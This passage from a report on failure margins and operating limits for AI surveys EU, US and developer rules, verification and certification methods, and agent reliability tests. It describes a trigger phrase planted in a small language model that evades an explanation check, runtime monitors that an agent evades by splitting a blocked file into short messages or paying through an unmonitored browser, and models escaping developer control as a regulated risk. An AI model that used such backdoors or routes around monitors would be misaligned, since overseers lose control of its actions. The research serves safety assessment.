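The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation for authorities and give other information to companies that build products on the models, so that those companies can understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This information includes the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as how much text a model can process at once. That maximum is a numerical operating limit, but a model may start making serious mistakes on much shorter texts.

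Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55, including evaluating the models, testing them adversarially (deliberately trying to make them misbehave) and reducing "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over the model. The article requires cybersecurity but does not name robustness as a requirement, so the robustness duty in Article 15 has no direct counterpart for these models.

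The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must decide in advance which systemic risks they will accept. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

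This margin separates the developer's estimate of the risk from the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. It has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that people will get around the safeguards.

Suppose a developer measures a model's hacking ability on a 100-point test and considers a score of 60 unacceptable. It thinks better prompting might add 6 points and new tools might add another 5 after release. Leaving safeguards aside, it needs a margin of at least 11 points. A model that scores 45 would pass, because its score could rise to only 56. A model that scores 52 could reach 63, so the developer would have to reduce the risk before releasing it, even though the test result was below 60.

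This margin applies to the whole model and to a few extreme harms, and doesn't depend on any condition that a user can control. A company that uses the model to summarise contracts therefore can't learn from it how long a contract can be before the summary becomes unreliable. The margin is more like the allowance for gauge error in a nuclear plant's shutdown setting than the distance between a hook's rated load and its breaking load. The developer chooses the size of the margin, since the Code requires only that it be appropriate to the risk.

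Under the Code, the developer must give details of the margin in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it doesn't have to publish the margin. The report must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the developer's justification would no longer hold, which is close to an operating envelope for the safety argument. The developer must publish a summary of the report only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the test results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken the safeguards if published.

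### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law leaves these thresholds to the developers, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident with certain causes, such as a cyberattack.

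When they release a new model, developers must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The restrictions are operating limits of a kind. A developer might prohibit medical diagnosis without a doctor's review, but the law doesn't require the developer to say whether it set this limit because the model performs badly at diagnosis or because it feared lawsuits. The taxonomy for automated vehicles has the same gap, since a boundary there can also have a business reason.

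Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer could therefore leave out a failure margin it had measured, for example if attackers could learn from it how much effort they need to break a safeguard.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. According to the report, it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents.

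Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Developers of certified models would get a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. Each certifying body would need its own plan for keeping risks acceptably low. That plan could require measured margins, or it could accept good documentation and a promise to monitor the model.

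The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor checks. If a developer's framework sets a threshold of 60 points, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test before release and that the model scored 45, which shows that the developer followed its framework. To find out how close the model really is to 60, the auditor would have to try other prompts and tools itself, which requires much deeper access to the model.

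### The White House accord and process standards

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers how each company supervises its work, through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments can't be enforced in court.

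The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers limits in more detail in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST asks organisations to document a system's "knowledge limits" and how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which developers built it. Organisations should also show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system can fail safely outside its knowledge limits. An organisation that followed this advice carefully could produce most of a five-part statement. But NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance or require organisations to publish the documents.

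ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires an AI policy, risk assessments, clear responsibilities and regular reviews. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets it, and a related standard sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it is little evidence about any particular AI model. The JRC similarly objected that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the EU Act is about risks to individuals.

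Process standards can still help with margins indirectly. A company with no system for keeping test results can't tell a deployer where its model started to fail, even if someone measured that point.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Several leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. The frameworks use different names for dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels", with tests meant to give a warning before a model reaches them.

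The early warning is necessary because developers test only periodically, and a model can improve a lot between tests. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which later versions have replaced, had a numerical buffer for this. The company planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew by a factor of 4. The tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would appear.

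Suppose the ability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, and a sixfold buffer means the test raises the alarm from 10 units. In the worst case, the developer tests at 9 units and sees nothing. If effective compute grows fourfold between tests, the next test comes at 36 units and raises the alarm well before 60. With a threefold buffer, the alarm would start at 20 units. The developer might then test at 19, see nothing, and test next at 76, after the model had become dangerous. In general, the buffer has to be larger than the growth between two tests.

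This calculation is as clear as the one for stall speeds, but it relies on a guess about the compute level at which the dangerous ability will appear. Engineers can measure an aeroplane's stall speed by stalling it, but a developer would have to train a dangerous model to find that level, so it has to extrapolate from weaker models.

The buffer also serves a different purpose from an operating limit. Developers use it to decide when to add safeguards, but deployers can't use it. Similarly, if a law required a chemical warehouse to install sprinklers once it stored more than 10 tonnes, with an inspection at 8 tonnes, the 2-tonne difference wouldn't help a customer decide how much of the chemical to put in a swimming pool.

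A model can be far below every threshold for dangerous capabilities and still be unreliable at ordinary work. Weaker models are usually further below these thresholds but make more mistakes in the tasks that customers give them.

### Proposals from late 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks and to publish safety plans and reports on new models. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill.

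The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause harm above the thresholds in SB 53 (50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds determine when the government may intervene, but they don't require a developer to stay any particular distance below them, and Baker Botts mentions no duty to give users operating limits. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it might override any future state requirement to publish margins.

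Singer and colleagues focus on how to implement SB 53, and they discuss how detailed the published frameworks should be. California could use that choice to get more information about thresholds and buffers without passing a new law. In their summary, they also call for stronger evaluation and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents, but they don't propose stated operating limits.

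The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model law from December 2026, is stricter about release. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute's short description doesn't mention operating limits or margins. But a ban needs a boundary between permitted and prohibited systems, and testers would have to decide how much uncertainty to allow for near it, as developers do under the EU Code.

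Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for certification. A certificate could confirm that someone measured a system's failure margin, or only that its developer has a sound management process, as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does. Certification leads to published limits only if it requires them.

### Whether any of them requires a published failure margin

None of these laws, codes and standards requires a developer to publish a failure margin. The EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin, but developers report its details to the AI Office. The EU AI Act will make many instructions for use public, but these don't have to include a failure margin. The table applies the five-part scheme to each instrument, using published summaries for the proposals and the accord.

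| Instrument | Condition that varies | Limit | Failure | Distance to failure | Measurement | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: instructions for use | Circumstances that affect performance | Intended purpose; input specifications when appropriate | Risks to health, safety and rights | Not required | Tested accuracy and metrics | Deployer; public for most Annex III uses |
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Same, in more detail | Same | Foreseeable unintended outcomes | Not required | Signed test logs and reports | Authorities, notified bodies |
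| EU Code of Practice | Mainly model capability | Developer's risk tiers | Systemic risks | Safety margin around the risk estimate | Model evaluations | AI Office; public may get a summary |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Model capability | Developer's thresholds; general restrictions on use | Catastrophic risks | Not required | Summary of risk assessments | Public, with redactions |
| SB 813, as introduced | Left to certifying body | Left to certifying body | Injury, damage and other serious risks | Left to certifying body | Outside certification | Depends on the body's plan |
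| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Internal controls, external auditor | Mainly the company |
| NIST framework | Conditions outside those of development | Organisation's own risk tolerance | Organisation decides | Not required | Documented tests | Organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Not required | Audit of management | Organisation, auditor |
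| Developers' frameworks | Model capability | Capability threshold | Severe misuse or loss of control | Sometimes a buffer before the threshold | Capability tests | Public, in outline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk from the model | Harm level at which a court may halt it | Biological weapon, cyberattack or escape | None in the summary | Developer tests, outside reviews | Public, Department of Commerce |
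| Future of Life Institute's model act | Danger from the system | Ban on the most dangerous systems | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | None in the summary | Independent testing before use | Not specified in the summary |

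## What theory says can be bounded in a learned system

A law can require developers to publish a failure margin only if someone can measure it. Engineers measure the margins of wings and hooks with fairly few tests. Researchers can also bound some failures of learned systems, but each method works only under particular conditions, some of which exclude the large models behind chatbots.

### Why a few tests can fix a physical limit

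A wing's lift follows a simple formula:

lift = ½ρ*V*²*SC*

Here ρ is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, and the wing stalls when *C* reaches its maximum, so the stall speed grows with the square root of the weight. If an aeroplane stalls at 100 knots when it weighs 60 tonnes, it should stall at 100 × √(70/60), or about 108 knots, when it weighs 70. Engineers can therefore calculate the stall speed at other weights after test pilots have checked a few.

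Calculating stall speed takes only a few variables, and engineers know the law that connects them. The result also changes smoothly; for example, another 100 kg raises the stall speed by less than a tenth of a knot. The stall itself can be abrupt, but it happens at the slow end of the speed range, so pilots can approach it by slowing down gradually from a safe speed.

An image classifier might take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. No known law connects those values to the word "pedestrian", so nobody can test a few pictures and calculate the results for the rest. Tiny changes to the values can also change the label. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a panda and changed its values by less than 1 percent of their range. The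 picture looked the same to people, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Researchers call an input altered to cause a mistake an adversarial example.

Goodfellow and his colleagues traced the effect largely to the number of inputs. Suppose a network multiplies each input by a weight of average size *w* and adds up the results. Changing one input by 0.007 moves the total by about 0.007*w*. Changing all 150,528 by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the total, moves it by about 1,054*w*. A network's output usually changes continuously, so a small enough change won't alter its answer, but how small differs from picture to picture.

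Distribution shift causes a different problem, because the changes may be large and nobody chooses them. Suppose one hospital prints a small mark on the X-rays of its sickest patients, and a network learns to rely on the mark. The network will do well in tests on that hospital's images and badly at a hospital that prints no marks. An engineer who didn't know about the mark would have no reason to vary it in the tests.

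### Wings change too, and frozen networks don't wear out

Physical limits such as stall speed can change with operating conditions. Ice on a wing, for example, lowers its maximum lift coefficient. If the coefficient falls by a quarter, a stall speed of 100 knots rises to 100 / √0.75, or about 115 knots, and the manual's speeds for a clean wing are no longer safe.

Metal also fatigues, and tests can miss this. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, although the manufacturer's test cabin had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. Engineers had earlier loaded the test cabin far beyond its working pressure, which made its metal more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aeroplanes.

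A frozen network has some advantages over a metal part. It is deterministic, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines and any randomness the developer adds, as chatbot developers usually do. It doesn't wear out, and every copy is the same, so the maker doesn't need to test twenty copies to see how much they vary. Engineers can also replay a failure exactly.

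The uncertainty comes mostly from the inputs. Aircraft engineers know that ice and fatigue change a wing and can test or inspect for both, but developers of a learned system have no comparable list of everything that might change its answer. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), describes the evidence a certifier would want but leaves open how much of it is enough for a function of a given criticality.

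### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

For some small networks, engineers can prove that a specific failure never happens within a stated region of inputs. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

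In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented *Reluplex*, a program that proves statements about such networks. One statement was that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching. The program searches for a counterexample, meaning any five input numbers in the stated ranges for which that option gets the best score. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds for every input in those ranges, including untested ones. Katz and colleagues proved this statement for all 42 networks to which it applied. For another statement, the program found a counterexample, which engineers could use to correct the network.

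An engineer could also measure the distance to failure by widening the region step by step until a counterexample appears, much as one might pull a hook until it breaks.

The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with network size. Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger, so it has two possible states. With 300 hidden neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* eliminates most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That limit applies to exact methods. Newer programs calculate a range for each neuron's output and can handle larger networks, but they give no answer if the ranges are too wide.

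Provers also need the network's weights, which companies rarely share, and a precise statement to prove. Such statements are easy to write for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write "every image that contains a pedestrian" as a set of ranges for pixel values. A proof also takes the inputs as given, so it offers no protection if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

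### A certified radius around one image

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee that works for much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and asks the network to classify them all. The most common answer becomes the answer of the "smoothed" classifier. Let *p*A be the probability of that answer, *p*B the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a distance of

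*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01. Then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much.

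The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values. A distance of 1.16, spread evenly over 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, changes each value by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Adding 0.1 to every value, as slightly brighter daylight might, produces a distance of about 39. The certificate covers any change within its radius, including one carefully chosen by an attacker, but it doesn't cover a modest change in the light.

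The radius guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a lorry for a bridge, images within the radius get the same wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with at least a given radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 percent at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by first removing the noise with an image-generating model. Their result at a radius of 1 was a little over 50 percent.

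Testers have to estimate *p*A from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the tester can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that *p*A is at least about 0.99993. With σ at 0.5, this caps the radius at about 1.9. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

A certified radius has most parts of a complete statement, including a named failure, a minimum distance and a level of confidence. But it applies to only one image at a time, and its unit is of little use to a driver or a nurse, who can't see how far the next image is from a certified one.

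### How many tests a failure rate needs

Testers can also set aside distances and count failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that passes 300 trials without a failure has a failure rate of at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With one failure in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

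To support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aeroplanes flying day and night would take 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't feasibly establish reliability at this level. They also examined two shortcuts. Models that extrapolate from the falling number of bugs still need too much testing. Running several separately written programs helps greatly only if they fail independently, which experiments can't confirm at rates this low. Their argument applied to ordinary software, so the problem isn't specific to learned systems. But developers of ordinary software can also rely on written requirements that they trace into the code.

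The rule of three is more useful for modest targets, provided that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 office tasks in a test, 30 of which involve tax. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its overall failure rate, but only about 10 percent on its failure rate for tax tasks. If an accountancy firm uses the model for tax half of the time, the firm can't use these results to rule out a failure rate of about 5 percent. That is fifty times the published figure, even though the model may be unchanged and the original bound correct.

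### Levy and Perl's certificate

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it applies, ε. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a road speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the provider chooses its own threshold.

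A method called RoMA makes small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. It checks whether these scores follow a normal curve and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. Suppose the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network chooses a wrong answer when its score reaches 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal curve the chance of reaching it is about one in a billion.

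The method can estimate very rare failures from relatively few samples because it extrapolates from a normal curve, so the estimate depends on the scores following that curve at the extremes. A thousand samples will almost never include a score six standard deviations out, so they can't show whether the curve still holds there. If extreme scores are more common than it predicts, the true failure rate could be many times higher than the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified.

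Some evidence suggests that the estimates are accurate at less extreme rates. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of the true value on ACAS Xu-type networks, which are small enough for an exact count. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours.

The case study, on a car's automatic emergency braking system, divides a target of one failure in a billion hours among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weights each by how often it occurs. Suppose there are no scratches, noise is always present, glare occurs in 1 percent of driving, and noise and glare each get half of the total. The system is then allowed 5 failures from noise in 10 billion hours of driving, and 5 from glare in 100 million hours of driving in glare. The developer would then sample images of pedestrians, apply RoMA to each, and combine the results using Hoeffding's inequality,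 which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

Levy and Perl call their study a proof of concept and leave tests on a real system for later. They don't report a measured failure rate for any braking system. They write that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but don't give the number. For a target of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second.

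Another problem is that the target is a rate per hour, whereas RoMA estimates a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and one wrong image may not stop the car from braking. Comparing the two figures would require working out how errors in single images combine to cause a failure to brake, which the case study doesn't do.

When researchers swapped random characters in language models' inputs to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, even after transformation. In an exhaustive check, the estimates of 94.44 and 93.94 percent were still close to the true values of 94.61 and 93.84 percent, but without normality there is no formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the changes, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning, which usually gives normally distributed scores. That may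 restore the guarantee, but it would then cover synonyms and not the typing errors that users will still make.

Khlaaf's distinction between random hardware faults and systematic software failures also applies to RoMA, which follows the aviation practice of treating failures as random events. She considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. Her objection can be partly answered, because a deterministic program still has a failure rate if its inputs vary at random. The Swiss axle counter always fails at 256 axles, so its failure rate depends on how often such trains run. But that rate is a poor guide to how often the counter would fail on a railway with different trains. Levy and Perl likewise limit their certificate to the agreed inputs and exclude deliberate attacks.

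### Finding the edge of the envelope

All these bounds need somebody to define the region in which they apply. Two papers from 2026 try to find that region from data.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, define a "competence envelope" as the conditions under which both a model's predictions and its explanations stay reliable. They measured it on a model that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. For predictions, they used a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90 percent of the time. For explanations, they measured how far the words the model relied on had shifted from a reference.

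With 2,400 training messages from January, the answer sets included the right answer 93 percent of the time in January but only 82 percent by May, as the war news in the messages changed. The explanations hardly changed over those months. Cutting the training data to 300 messages made the explanations unstable but barely affected how often the answer sets included the right answer. A developer who checked only the answer sets or only the explanations could therefore miss a problem with the other.

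The paper also proves that some failures cannot be detected by any test of a model's predictions. Two models can be identical except that one also reacts to a feature that never appears in the test data, such as a trigger phrase that an attacker planted during training. Both models get the same score on every accuracy test that uses this data, but they behave differently once the feature appears in use. In the paper's constructed example, one model's accuracy was 82 percent and the other's was 41 percent.

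This weakens a claimed advantage of Levy and Perl's method, that an inspector doesn't need access to the model's internals. Such an inspector would miss a planted trigger outside the agreed inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues argue that certifiers need internal access to rule out failures of this kind, but access isn't always enough. When they planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, the attack's success rate reached at least 99 percent, and their own check of the model's explanations missed it because they ran the check only on clean text.

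They also built a monitor that estimates reliability without knowing the right answers. When the Telegram model declined the 30 percent of messages rated riskiest, its error rate fell from 29 percent on all messages to 23 percent on the rest.

At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition gets a score that is highest at that point and falls with distance. The method combines the scores α₁, α₂ and so on into

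α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

If a new condition scores 0.6 against one recorded condition and 0.5 against another, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold set using held-out records.

The method was tested on two collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu whose correct operational design domain (ODD) was already known. More than 99 percent of the conditions it accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59 percent of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights hadn't visited large parts of the domain. As a runtime monitor, it would give many unnecessary warnings, but because its score falls gradually, it could warn a crew before the aircraft reached the edge of the domain.

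Christensen and colleagues state that their ODD shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If the records include dangerous flights, the ODD will include the conditions they flew in. The competence envelope is closer to an operating envelope because its boundary depends on how well the model performs. But it needs labelled test data for each set of conditions, and those data may not exist for a new use.

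### One envelope for each application

Khlaaf proposes assessing the risk of each intended use of a general-purpose model separately. She considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first assess a model for every conceivable task. A model that invents a reference might embarrass an advertising agency, but the same mistake in a court filing could make a client lose the case. The two uses differ in the severity of the failure and in the probability that somebody notices it in time.

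In Khlaaf's method, assessors first define the ODD for a use, then list the hazards within it and rate each by severity and likelihood. For example, she rates biased text that harms some groups as critical in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. That range is too wide to count as a measured margin, and she calls estimating such probabilities an open problem. Once the use is defined, a statistical test could narrow the range. If 3,000 sampled answers for one recruitment firm contain no biased text, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate for that firm's kind of question.

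The approach also divides the work sensibly, because a hospital or law firm knows how it uses a general-purpose model, while the developer can't know every use. The user organization would still need information from the developer, and a small firm may lack both the staff and the data for a proper assessment.

### Open-ended use and runtime monitors

One objection is that no list of conditions can cover a system whose users may ask for anything. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes why the problem is worse for AI than for an aeroplane. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour depends on the wording of the request and on the tools it can use. The supplier may also update the model without the deployer's control, so an accurate ODD could be wrong a month later.

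Developers can instead make a narrower promise, which Lee and colleagues describe as an "envelope-constrained claim". Under this claim, a system is safe as long as it stays within a validated envelope and moves to a safe state when a monitor detects that it has left. The safe state might be stopping, working with fewer functions or handing over to a person. The developer then doesn't have to list everything that could happen outside the envelope, but the monitor has to recognise when the system leaves it, and a safe state has to exist. Stopping may not be safe for an agent that is halfway through moving a company's customer records, because it may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

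Monitoring is also uncommon in practice. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and found that at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring in operation.

A monitor can check an AI agent's actions instead of trying to judge whether a request is familiar. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around a model should enforce safety, because training alone is not enough for agents that run code or change databases. It also argues that agents should supply evidence that others can check. For example, an agent that reports a finished repair might have to attach the test results.

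Action limits can be very firm. If a monitor blocks any payment that would take an agent's total for the day above $1,000, the agent can't pay out more than that, whatever the user asks and however badly the model reasons. Nobody needs to know the model's failure margin, because ordinary code enforces the limit, and engineers can inspect that code.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it must decide on each action before it happens and can't undo it afterward. Such a monitor can enforce a spending cap or a ban on sending messages after the user withdraws permission, because it can identify the action that would break the rule. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent requests a payment, the monitor can't tell whether a confirmation will follow, and it can't reverse the payment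 if none does.

Many important rules also depend on meaning. To stop an agent from emailing personal information to strangers, a monitor has to recognise personal information. The monitor is usually another learned model, which makes its own mistakes. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate emails, up to the useless extreme of blocking every email. Ray shows that a developer can sometimes guarantee a maximum rate of missed violations, but only if future violations resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Someone who deliberately disguises personal information breaks that assumption.

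The monitor can also change the agent's behaviour. An agent that can't send a file might paste the file's contents into several short messages. Ray therefore warns that records of an agent working without a monitor may not show how well the monitor will perform.

A monitor can act only on what passes through it. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents' tool use, cites an established theoretical result that monitors can enforce only rules whose violation is detectable in the sequence of actions they observe. The guarantee in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) similarly depends on where the developer installs the monitor. If an agent can also pay through a web browser that the monitor doesn't cover, a $1,000 cap enforced by the monitor no longer limits the company's loss.

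Limits on a model's actions help least when the harm comes from what it writes. A model that leaves a penalty clause out of a contract summary has taken no forbidden action, so a spending cap or a list of permitted tools won't prevent the omission. The deployer still needs to know how often the model makes this mistake and on what kinds of contract.

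## Experiments that measure where AI models fail

A law firm that wants to know how often a model omits penalty clauses from contract summaries has to test the model on contracts like the firm's own. Researchers publish many tests of this kind, but most report a success rate under one fixed set of conditions. Only a few published experiments make a condition harder step by step until the model fails too often, which testers have to do to find a failure margin.

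### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, an agent handles customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

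Each model attempted every task five times. The team also tested five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

Their consistency formula is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the agent completes a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent completes it always or never, 0.36 for four completions (*p* = 0.8), and 0.04 for three. If every run were a coin toss, the true consistency would be 0. But some tasks would come out the same way five times by luck, and the average score over many tasks would be about 0.2. Five runs therefore make a very inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is.

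Even so, consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed a task they had completed on another attempt. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, by amounts that varied widely between models. Sensitivity to wording is harder for a deployer to deal with than an unreliable tool, which can be repaired, because the deployer can't make customers use the tester's phrasing.

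An agent that flagged the tasks it was likely to fail could partly make up for the lack of a published operating limit. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and completes 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks to check. On GAIA, models' confidence has not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it has become worse.

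Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this overall score. They calculate safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that causes a disaster (severity 1) in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that makes a minor error (severity 0.25) in 4 percent. Averaging the safety score with other scores would make the disasters even harder to see. Newer models broke the customer-service rules less often. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

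The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Another language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Where possible, the team used settings that reduce randomness, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

The main weakness for measuring margins is that the tools failed at only one rate. An agent that copes with a 20 percent failure rate might break down at 30 percent or at 80, so the result is comparable to a proof test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that let testers adjust such settings, so that they could look for the breaking point.

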